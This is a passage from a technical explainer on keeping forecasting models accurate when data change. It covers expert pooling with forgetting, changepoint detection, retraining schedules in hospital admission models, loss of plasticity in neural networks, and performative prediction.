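2 × (pool's forecast − outcome) × (pool's forecast − expert j's forecast).

Suppose the pool forecast 60,000 megawatts (MW) and demand was 58,000. An expert that forecast 57,000 gains 12 million points, because following it would have moved the pool's forecast in the right direction. One that forecast 61,000 loses 4 million. Experts with negative totals get no weight, and the rest share the weight in proportion to their totals. The rule has no learning rate to tune. It doesn't discount old scores, so only the corrections discount old data.

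### The bound on memory length

For a single correction with memory length h, Wang, Goude and Yao compare its total squared error with that of the best coefficients, which may move from day to day. Leaving out smaller terms, the difference is at most

C₁dT/h + C₂hP

where d is the number of coefficients, T is the number of days, P is the total distance that the best coefficients move, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The two terms express the trade-off between noise and lag. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

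h = √(C₁dT/(C₂P)),

which is of order √(dT/P). If the best coefficients move four times as far in the same period, the best memory is half as long. If they never move, the longest memory is best.

Nobody knows P in advance, but running several memory lengths makes that matter much less. If each length is 1.5 times the one before, any best value between 20 and 5,000 days is within a factor of about 1.22 of one of them. Using that length instead of the best one raises the sum of the two terms by at most 2%. Combining N experts adds a further loss of order √(NT), but it also bounds the pool's loss relative to that of the best base forecaster.

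The guarantee has two limits. It compares the pool with the best single memory length for the whole period, not with one that switches at a break, so only tests can show that MELO adapts its memory. It also assumes that the corrections' coefficients stay within bounds. Forgetting does not ensure this, as windup shows, but the coefficients did stay within bounds in the French test.

### The French electricity test

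The test ran for 746 days, from 1 January 2019 to 15 January 2021. Each day the program forecast average national demand, then received the true figure and updated itself. It had no information about the lockdown. The figures below are root mean squared errors in MW, so large errors count heavily.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
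| Best single base forecaster | 946.6 | 3,201.3 | 1,076.2 | 1,298.3 |
| Pool of base forecasters only | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| Pool of corrections only | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| MELO, with both | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |
| MELO's reduction relative to the base pool | 9.8% | 55.7% | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| Best single correction, chosen in hindsight | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
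| TabICL, updated daily | 670.3 | 2,943.6 | 687.4 | 1,036.2 |
| TabICL with policy data | 668.0 | 1,132.6 | 699.5 | 723.4 |

The pool moved towards short memories during lockdown. The corrections held 88% of the weight, and those with memories under 100 days held 44%. The base forecaster that repeats yesterday's demand rose from 0.5% to 9.7% of the weight, while the five more complex ones together fell from 41.3% to 2.4%.

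It is less clear how much of the gain comes from having several memories. MELO's overall error was 4.6% below that of the best single correction, but a resampling test could not rule out chance. Any single forgetting factor from 0.95 to 0.9998 gave an overall error between 687 and 751 MW, compared with 1,163 MW for the correction that never forgets. Most of the improvement on this data therefore came from having a correction that forgets at all. Using many corrections mainly spares the builder from choosing one, though during lockdown MELO did beat the best single correction by more than chance would explain.

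TabICL, the rival in the last two rows, is a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables of data. Wang, Goude and Yao reran it each day with the full history up to that point. Without policy data it did badly in lockdown, presumably because years of ordinary days outnumbered a few weeks of unusual ones. When they gave it the Oxford Government Response Index, which tracks governments' pandemic measures, its lockdown error fell by more than 60%. MELO still had a lower overall error without using the index, although the difference during lockdown could have been due to chance. Adding the TabICL forecast that used the index to MELO's base forecasters and to its pool cut the overall error to 601.9 MW, so knowing about a cause of the change still helped a pool that adapted quickly.

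The 34.7% is measured against base forecasters that nobody had retrained since 2018. A power company would probably have updated its models, leaving less error for the corrections to remove. All methods also received actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real use would be larger.

### Where the corrections added little

MELO improved on the base pool by only 0.30% and 0.24% on two other datasets, one for predicting temperatures at weather stations and the other for predicting when food deliveries would arrive. Wang, Goude and Yao attribute the small gains to base forecasters that made nearly the same errors, with average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 in the French data. If all forecasters miss by the same amount in the same direction, recombining their forecasts helps little. The suggested check is to measure this correlation before deployment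 and expect little gain if it exceeds 0.95.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. When they reran the French test with only one base forecaster at a time, leaving no differences between forecasters to exploit, the corrections still cut the error by an average of 568 MW. Adding a constant can remove the errors that a lasting shift in demand causes, however similar the forecasters are. The weather and delivery data may have contained no such shift, and three datasets are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

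### Storing models for regimes that return

MELO keeps no separate record of what it learned during a lockdown, so it would have to relearn the pattern if another lockdown came years later. Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes (2023), in *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*, point out that such relearning wastes computing time and causes larger errors until the model catches up. A forecasting system can instead store a model for each regime and reuse it when the regime returns. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) explains that this requires a stored description of each regime that a program can test against new data.

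*Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) labels each stored forecaster with only the mean and standard deviation of the data it has handled. New data go to the forecaster with the nearest label. If that label is still too far from the new data, the program copies the forecaster, trains the copy on the new data and adds it to the pool. It deletes forecasters that stay idle for too long. The method reduced errors by up to 24% on data with strongly recurring regimes, and it doesn't need to keep old records, which may be private.

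But two regimes can have the same mean and spread and still need different forecasts. After the supermarket's covered car park has changed how rain affects the grocer's sales, their average may be much the same. A system that labels regimes by mean and spread could then bring back an old model that gets every rainy day wrong.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, judge a match by prediction errors instead. Their method, MICE, uses a fixed neural network that classifies each new case using labelled examples supplied with it, so MICE stores a regime as a set of examples. When a stretch of data ends, MICE compares the network's error when using an existing set with its error when using examples from that stretch. If the existing set adds no more than two percentage points of error, MICE merges the two sets. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

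MICE recognises the return of an earlier regime by weighting the stored sets and several windows of recent examples by their losses on only the latest labelled batch. A longer record would still favour the previous regime, as the 100 days of term did in the grocer's pool. The weights are proportional to e^(−10 × loss), so a set whose average loss is 0.3 lower than another's gets about 20 times the weight.

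Recall helps most when a regime is slow to relearn. Suppose a stored set gives 95% accuracy immediately, while relearning reaches 65%, 75%, 85% and then 95% after one to four batches. The stored set is ahead by 30, 20 and 10 points on successive batches. The average gain is 6 points if the regime lasts ten batches and 1.5 points if it lasts 40. The first batch is excluded because its labels arrive too late to guide the choice. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the network learned some regimes from 50 examples and needed more than 1,000 for others. When 50 examples are enough, a program that discards old data after a break does nearly as well as one that recalls a stored set.

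A match can also be false, because recent errors can't distinguish two regimes until the regimes require different forecasts. If the supermarket opens in May and demand falls from 100 punnets to 60, the first days may look exactly like the start of the student holidays. The holiday model will fit them well, and a grocer who trusts the match will expect demand to recover in September.

MICE limits the damage by mixing its choice with the prediction from a plain window of recent examples, weighting the two according to their discounted past losses. Wu and colleagues proved that, over a discounted total equivalent to ten batches, the mixture's loss can exceed the plain window's by at most 2 ln 2, about 1.39. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, that allows an average excess of 0.14 per batch, which is noticeable but not disastrous. In tests on 29 real data streams, the method had the highest average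 accuracy of those compared and beat the plain window on 24 streams.

A stored model can be outdated even if it is the correct match. For example, a model trained on last summer's holiday data doesn't account for a price rise the following March. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) treats a stored model as a quick starting point that may still need repair if the data have changed since.

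Stored examples also help only if they come from a single regime. In one test by Wu and colleagues, sets of 500 examples whose boundaries matched those of the regimes raised accuracy by 3.09 points over a program that emptied its memory after each detected break. When they shifted the regime boundaries by 200 examples, so that some sets mixed two regimes, accuracy was 3.67 points lower than that program's. Realigning the sets restored a gain of 3.01 points. A library of old models therefore depends on break alarms that locate the boundaries accurately.

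## Detecting a break and retraining the model

A builder who wants to retrain a model only after a real change also needs a test that can distinguish a lasting shift from ordinary variation while there are still few records from after the change.

### Cumulative sums

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in the 1950s. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the starting point of online changepoint detection, in which a program checks each record as it arrives instead of searching a finished series.

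Suppose the grocer wants to know when strawberry demand has fallen. The shop carries spare stock, so the till records all demand, and the forecast stays at 100 punnets. Each day the program updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + forecast − demand − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, here 5 punnets, is usually half of the smallest shift worth detecting. While the forecast is right, the errors average zero and the allowance keeps pulling the total back down. If average demand falls by more than 5 punnets and stays there, the total tends to climb. A second total with the signs reversed detects rises. In the series below, daily demand varies by about 10 punnets around its average, which falls by 15 after day 10.

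| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast minus demand | 4 | −8 | 12 | 15 | 9 | −11 | −3 | 6 | −9 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 9 | 19 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 26 | 30 | 44 |

With a threshold of 20, the test gives a false alarm on day 5, after three slow days in a row, and detects the real fall on day 12. Raising the threshold to 40 prevents the false alarm but delays detection until day 14. With either threshold, the total also shows when the break happened, because it was last zero on day 10.

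The same trade-off holds over longer periods. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 39 days with the lower threshold and every 340 days with the higher one. Detecting a fall of 15 punnets takes about three days on average with the lower threshold and five with the higher one. Raising the threshold here makes false alarms much rarer and adds only about two days of delay, because the delay grows in proportion to the threshold while the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially.

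A model that keeps adapting shrinks the errors that the test uses to detect a break. With λ = 0.9, the error after the break shrinks by a tenth each day, so after a fall of 15 punnets the total would peak at about 48 on average. A test with a threshold of 50 would often miss the fall. The builder can avoid this by running the test on the errors of a frozen copy of the model.

### Adaptive windowing

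The allowance in CUSUM requires a guess about how large the next shift will be. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need one. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007, and Cabrera Martin and colleagues count it among the seminal methods of drift detection. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, for example a 1 for each wrong classification and a 0 for each correct one. After each new value, the program tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It compares the averages of the two parts, and if they differ by more than

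ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it drops the oldest values and tests again. The setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step.

If a fraud model was wrong on 10% of the last 500 payments and its error rate jumps to 60%, ADWIN with δ = 0.05 needs about 23 new payments to detect the change. It needs about 190 to detect a jump to 30%, or about 300 with δ = 0.001. Many implementations use a tighter formula that lets them detect changes sooner. They also summarize old values in groups of increasing size instead of storing each one.

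ADWIN's window grows between breaks and shrinks to the recent records after one. ADWIN therefore determines how much past data to keep as well as signaling breaks, and a builder can fit the model to the records in the window.

### The probability of a new regime

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate how likely it is that a break has occurred. Their method tracks the *run length*, the time since the last break. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, along with a separate forecast fitted only to the data since that break. The *hazard* is the chance that a regime ends at any given step. When a new record arrives, the program does the following:

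1. It multiplies the probability of each run length by how likely the record was under that run's forecast.
2. It moves a share of each result, equal to the hazard, to run length zero. The rest moves to a run length one step longer.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and updates each run's forecast with the new record.

The overall forecast is the average of the separate forecasts, weighted by these probabilities.

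Suppose the hazard is 0.01. A long run forecasts 100 punnets with a standard deviation of 10, and a new run, with no data yet, forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 40. If customers then want 65 punnets, that demand is about 78 times as likely under the new run, so the new run's probability rises from 1% to 44%. A second day at 62 raises the probability of a new regime above 99%. If demand returns to 98 instead, the probability drops to about 5%, and the program in effect treats the first day as an outlier.

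Adams and MacKay ran the method on 4,050 readings from the drilling of a well, three years of Dow Jones returns and a century of coal-mine disasters. In the well data, the drops in run length matched the visible jumps, and the method's uncertainty increased after each one. They plotted the results and marked known events such as the 1973 oil embargo, but did not count false alarms or compare the method with other detectors. The builder still has to choose the hazard, which Adams and MacKay set at 1/250 for the first two series and 1/1,000 for the third. The method also assumes that the new regime has nothing in common with the old one, which is too drastic if, for example, a grocer's customers start buying 15% less.

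### Late outcomes and changed inputs

Cabrera Martin and colleagues define detection delay as the time between a change and the alarm. Any detector that relies on forecast errors must wait for the outcomes. If a hospital model predicts which patients will return within 30 days, a CUSUM test that needs five days of errors will raise the alarm about 35 days after the break. Lowering the threshold might shorten this delay by two days. When the alarm comes, the hospital has only about five days of complete records since the break, which is little data for retraining.

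Incomplete outcomes can also cause false alarms. A patient who comes back on day 3 counts as a return immediately, but the hospital can't count anyone as staying away until day 30. A program that records each outcome as soon as it is known will therefore record only returns in the first month of monitoring. It should wait until all the patients discharged on a given day have reached day 30 before recording any of their outcomes.

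Some detectors need no outcomes because they monitor the inputs or the model's own outputs, but they can raise an alarm about a harmless change. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, followed a model that used the details nurses record when patients arrive at an emergency department. They measured changes in the inputs with the *population stability index*, which multiplies the change in each category's share of patients by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. A split between two categories that moves from 50–50 to 75–25 scores 0.27, and anything above 0.25 counts as a substantial change.

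The index for the patients' main complaints was above 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023. An alarm based on that index would have gone off almost from the start, although in 2018 the original model still did about as well as retrained versions.

A relation can also change while the inputs look the same. Khamesi and colleagues give an example with two variables. At first, each variable carries over a fixed share of its own previous value. After the break, each carries over that share of the other variable's previous value instead, with the sign reversed for one of them. Both variables keep the same average and spread, and they remain uncorrelated with each other at any one time, so checking each day's values separately does not reveal the break. But if the share is 0.9, the squared errors of forecasts that still use the old relation become about 9.5 times as large. Their detector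 estimates the relation by recursive least squares and monitors the estimate for changes.

### After the alarm

Discarding all data from before the break suits a large and certain change, but it makes forecasts noisier at first because the model has few records to learn from. For a model with d coefficients and n new records, the typical forecast error from noise is roughly σ√(d/n), where σ is the daily scatter. With ten coefficients and a scatter of 10 punnets, that error takes about 40 days to fall to 5 punnets. If the break moved demand by only 5 punnets, the old model is better until then.

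When an alarm is doubtful, a milder response is more suitable, such as a temporary cut in λ. Lowering λ to 0.9 for 20 days reduces the weight of all older records to about an eighth, and λ can then return to 0.99. If the alarm was false, the grocer gets a few weeks of jumpier forecasts but keeps years of records.

Refitting only part of the model works when most of the relation has survived. If customers buy less but respond to rain and promotions as before, the grocer needs to re-estimate only the constant. By the same formula, that takes four days instead of 40 to bring the error from noise down to 5 punnets. (A stored model is quicker still if this regime has occurred before.)

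Having people decide whether to retrain makes most sense when outcomes arrive late, when a bad forecast would do a lot of harm, or when the data may be faulty. If a grocer's till stops recording card payments, the forecast errors look much the same as if a new supermarket had opened nearby, but retraining on the till's records would make the forecasts worse. The grocer can check the till and see whether a supermarket has opened. A chain with thousands of products can't investigate every alarm this way, so it has to reserve human review for the largest ones.

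### Two hospital simulations

Williams and colleagues trained their model on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time. They kept one version fixed and refitted two others on all the data so far, one every quarter and the other every half-year.

They used *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each version ranked patients. The curve plots the share of admitted patients the model flags against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at each cut-off for flagging. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen admitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

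A bed manager needs a count of beds as well as a ranking of patients. The model forecasts that count by adding up the patients' probabilities, so for three patients at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 it forecasts 1.5 beds. Halving every probability would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but cut the forecast to 0.75 beds.

| | Fixed model, training data | Fixed model, 2018–2023 | Half-yearly retraining | Quarterly retraining |
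|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average daily error in beds | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Average gap between stated and observed probabilities | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained versions.) The fixed model ranked patients slightly better in later years than in its training data, but its bed counts became much less accurate. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

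The error that rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds appears to measure lasting bias rather than the typical daily error. With about 180 visits a day, even well-calibrated probabilities would usually miss by several beds through chance alone, so the average could be as low as 0.04 only if days with too many forecast beds cancelled days with too few. This bias is naturally close to zero on the data used for fitting. A bias of 7.42 beds is about 12% of the hospital's daily admissions. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

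Retraining did not stop the bed error from rising, and a likely reason is that the training set kept all the old data. By the last quarter of 2023, the most recent three months made up only about 3% of the training records. The difference between half-yearly and quarterly retraining is probably noise. Both versions had the same training data in every first and third quarter. Using those quarters as a baseline, Williams and colleagues found no significant effect of the extra retraining.

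*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared more schedules, using 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital. The test ran for five years from July 2019. Here the bed error is the average size of the daily miss, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, and the figures are not comparable with those above.

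| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily miss in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Fortnightly and monthly retraining were not significantly worse than weekly retraining. This doesn't prove that the three schedules work equally well, but a difference of 0.16 beds would hardly matter to a ward. The fixed model's error grew from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. Its forecasts were mostly too low. The model retrained every three years ranked patients as well as the weekly one, but its error in beds was more than twice as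 large.

Both simulations used records from years when nobody acted on these forecasts, so they don't show what happens when a model is retrained on outcomes that its own forecasts have changed.

### Alarms or schedules

In the paediatric results, half-yearly retraining beat quarterly and two-yearly beat yearly, so performance didn't get steadily worse as retraining became rarer. Part of this may be luck in where the retraining dates fell, since a model refitted just before a break keeps using the old pattern until the next date. With a quarterly schedule and a break at a random time, the average wait is about six weeks. An alarm can cut this to days if outcomes arrive quickly. Spammers, an example in the textbook chapter *Dealing with Change*, alter their messages as filters improve, so no fixed retraining schedule will match their timing.

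Retraining on a schedule needs no threshold, gives staff a fixed date for testing the new version, and picks up drift too slow to trigger an alarm. In the grocer's CUSUM test, demand could settle 4 punnets below the forecast without the total tending to climb. Computing time was no obstacle in the paediatric study, where a full retraining took about five minutes on four high-end processors. Where little changes, as in the retail data Zanotti used, neither alarms nor frequent retraining will help much.

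Neither hospital study tested an alarm. In the paediatric paper, Williams and colleagues suggest retraining whenever the bed error crosses a set limit, with monthly retraining as a possible minimum. Combining the two seems the sensible default when outcomes arrive within days, because an alarm shortens the wait after a sudden break and monthly retraining limits the damage if the alarm misses one. The quantity to monitor is the one staff use, which in these hospitals is the number of beds.

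### Networks that overwrite old skills

Refitting a hospital model on all its data is cheap, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that doing the same for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Developers would therefore like to keep training their existing network using only the new data.

The best-known danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned before. The network stores everything it learns in the same set of weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its units. Training on new records changes those weights to reduce the errors on those records, even if the errors on older ones grow. For example, if a grocer has a network that forecasts both strawberry and turnip sales and trains it for a month on strawberries only, its turnip forecasts may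 get worse even though turnip demand has not changed. The builder sets a forgetting factor directly but doesn't set how fast a network forgets, because that depends on which weights the new task needs.

One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and another is to add new units for new tasks. The third main remedy, rehearsal, mixes a small store of old examples into the new training data. After a break, some of those examples are wrong, and rehearsing them reinforces the outdated relation. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) combined rehearsal with a detector that compares the network's uncertainty on new and earlier examples of each class. When the detector finds a change, the program replaces the stored examples of that class with a few current ones. On four image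 datasets with artificial changes, this method matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with far fewer labelled examples and far less computing.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn from new data, whether or not it remembers the old. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by training networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling accuracy meant worse learning. The networks got up to 88% of test images right in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

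Another experiment trained a network on image classes added five at a time, up to 100, while keeping the earlier classes in the training data. At first the network did better than a fresh one trained on the same images. After about 40 classes it did worse, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a network controlled a simulated four-legged robot. Its walking improved for about 3 million time steps and then got much worse. The floor and the task never changed, so any change in the network's data came from its own behaviour.

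As plasticity falls, some of the network's units output zero for every input, and training can no longer adjust the weights that feed them. In one test on handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units were in this state after 800 tasks. The remaining units become more alike, and the weights grow, which tends to slow learning. The least-squares models of the earlier sections don't have this problem, because their solution depends on the weighted records and hardly at all on the coefficients' starting values.

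Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a tiny share of the least useful units during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the size of its outgoing weights. A replacement unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the network's outputs barely change at first, and the algorithm does not replace it again for a set number of updates. In the experiment with 100 classes, one unit in the last layer was replaced about every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. Penalising large weights also helped in many tests, as did *Shrink and Perturb*, which shrinks the weights and adds a little noise. Adam, one of the most common training methods, made the loss of plasticity worse.

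Later work suggests that the best remedy depends on the network. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that penalising large weights kept a deep image network near perfect training accuracy but hardly helped a simpler one. Shrink and Perturb worked well on their language tasks but erratically on images. They also found that sudden changes cause most of the loss of plasticity. A simple network's training accuracy on digit images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks when the labels changed abruptly at each new task, but stayed nearly perfect when the labels changed in 50 small steps between tasks.

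A network may lose plasticity over a long period even when change is gradual. Dohare and colleagues saw this in a problem whose inputs changed slowly, although their network had only five hidden units. Liu and Mou suggest imitating gradual change after a real break by mixing old and new records and raising the share of new ones step by step. This protects later learning, but forecasts made during the transition still partly reflect the old relation.

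Larger networks hold out longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) each time. After every round of eight, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually got slower at it. The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

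T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

for P parameters, so doubling the size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits a 2025 result by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion. The formula rests on eight fairly small models, though, and the measured slowdown in the larger ones was slight. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so a constant stream of data is no protection.

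Warning signs are not fully reliable. *FIRE* (2026) lists inactive units and growing weights among the possible indicators, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that no single measure tracked the decline in all their models. Accuracy can also be hard to interpret. In *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) found that accuracy reflected plasticity well in a test where loss of plasticity was the only problem, but they don't expect this to hold when there are other problems. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) showed that the average error during a task can rise just because the error is higher at the start of each new task, even if the network ends every task as accurate as before.

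A more direct test is to train a fresh network on the same records, as Dohare and colleagues did in the experiment with 100 classes. If the fresh network forecasts better on data that neither has seen, the old one has become a poor starting point and the builder should replace it.

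## Measuring whether the forecast changes what it forecasts

Training a new network on the same records doesn't help if the old network's forecasts shaped those records, because the new network then learns partly from the old one's effects. The feedback strength β determines how large those effects are and whether repeated retraining converges. A builder can sometimes work out β from the retraining history, but only if nothing else is changing, so measuring it usually takes an experiment.

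### Data that depend on the model

Machine learning researchers call this problem *performative prediction*. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) dates the field from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

Ordinary training assumes a single source of data. In performative prediction, every model θ has its own source, D(θ), the distribution of the records that people generate while θ is in use. Write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the average loss of model θ on data generated while model θ′ is in use. There are then two different things a builder might look for:

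- a stable point θₛ, which has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) of all models θ;
- a *performatively optimal* model θₒ, which has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models θ.

Finding the optimum requires comparing candidates using the data that each one's own use would generate, instead of comparing them all on the same data as in the search for a stable point.

Suppose the grocer also sells figs and always has enough of them. Regular customers buy 10 boxes a day. The more boxes the grocer expects to sell, the bigger the display, and for every box in the forecast, passers-by buy an extra half a box. Average sales are then

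outcome = s + βf

where f is the forecast, s = 10 is the external part and β = 0.5. If the first forecast is 10, the shop sells 15. Retraining on those sales gives a forecast of 15, which leads to sales of 17.5. The next forecasts are 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach the stable point, s/(1−β) = 20. There the errors average zero, although half of the sales happen only because of the forecast.

If the spread of daily sales is the same at every forecast, 20 also has the smallest mean squared error. If display sales are erratic, the spread may instead grow with the forecast. Say the standard deviation of sales is a quarter of the forecast. At 20, the mean squared error is then 5² = 25. At 16, the shop sells 18 on average, so the forecast is 2 too low, but the standard deviation is only 4 and the mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. This is the lowest error of any forecast, so 16 is performatively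 optimal. It isn't stable, since retraining would raise it to 18. Its error is lower than at 20 only because a smaller display makes sales easier to predict, so searching for the performative optimum can reward a model for changing sales as well as for predicting them.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. A builder can check that a model is stable using only the data from its own use, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

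### When retraining settles down

The classic condition for retraining to converge, as Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate it, is

εL/γ < 1

L replaces the original β, which has another meaning here. The first quantity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's coefficients move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that records would have to travel to turn one set into the other. L limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit, and γ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The ratio L/γ limits how far the best-fitting model moves when the data move by one unit.

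So εL/γ is the most the next model can move when the current one moves by one unit. If it is below 1, each retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point. For a forecast of one average with squared error, L/γ is 1 and ε is the absolute value of β, so this condition means β must lie between −1 and 1.

The condition fails where people act on cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's likelihood of graduating jumps at the score below which schools step in to help. With such a jump, a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data, so no finite ε exists. In their extreme example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is one half or less, and 0 whenever it is higher. No forecast is stable, and a model retrained on the latest data alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 forever.

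A plain average of all the data so far does better in this example. It stays near one half while the outcomes split about evenly between zeros and ones, and no constant forecast would have fitted them noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that if a learning method's average regret shrinks to zero, a random choice among all the models it has produced is stable in the long run, however people respond. The result holds without the condition above, but it doesn't make the forecasts good. Like the regret of the grocer's pool of experts, the guarantee compares models on outcomes that the forecasts have already influenced.

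### Feedback and the gain

Full retraining on the latest data corresponds to a gain of 1. For any gain g, the update is

new f = f + g(s + βf − f)

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − g(1−β). The forecast settles if this factor is between −1 and 1, that is, if g(1−β) is between 0 and 2.

| β | Stable point if s = 10 | Factor with g = 1 | Factor with g = 0.1 | Rounds to halve the distance with g = 0.1 |
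|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 69 |
| 1.2 | none above zero | 1.2 | 1.02 | never (it doubles in 35) |

With β = 0.5, a forecast with a gain of 0.1 adjusts as slowly as one with a gain of 0.05 and no feedback. That is why the forecast for the sold-out strawberries, where β was also 0.5, closed only 5% of the remaining distance to its stable point each day. Positive feedback also makes the forecast noisier, because a chance rise in sales raises the forecast, which raises sales again. At a gain of 0.1, feedback roughly doubles the variance that noise adds to the forecast, from 0.053σ² to 0.103σ². A gain that suited the shop without feedback may therefore not suit it with feedback.

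Self-defeating forecasts have the opposite problem. A road might have a delay of 10 minutes if nobody sees a forecast, with every minute of forecast delay diverting enough drivers to shorten the real delay by 1.5 minutes. The stable forecast is then 4 minutes. Starting from a forecast of 5 minutes, full retraining gives forecasts of 2.5, 6.25, 0.6 and 9.1 minutes, and each error is 1.5 times the last. A real delay can't be negative, so the forecasts would end up alternating between 0 and 10. The forecasts settle with any gain below 2/2.5 = 0.8, and a gain of 0.4 reaches the stable point in one step. Old data are useful here even though nothing external has changed, because they stop the forecast from overcorrecting. A government that re-estimates its model of inflation while acting on the results is in a similar loop.

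If β is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every positive gain, so a smaller gain slows the growth but can't stop it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a matching result for models with many inputs that take a small training step after each record. If β is below 1 and no input vector has a norm above 1, the error stays bounded for any constant step size below 2/(1−β).

### Reading β from two retrainings

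Hardt also shows how to obtain β without an experiment. If the external part stays the same, each retraining moves the forecast β times as far as the one before. The fig forecasts went from 10 to 15 and then to 17.5, so

β = (17.5 − 15)/(15 − 10) = 0.5.

The external part is then 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable point is 20. The grocer can go straight to that point after two retrainings. For a model with many inputs, Hardt multiplies the two changes in each case's forecast, averages the products over all cases, and divides by the average square of the first change. The mix of cases may change from round to round. If β differs between cases, the same ratio works for each type of case separately.

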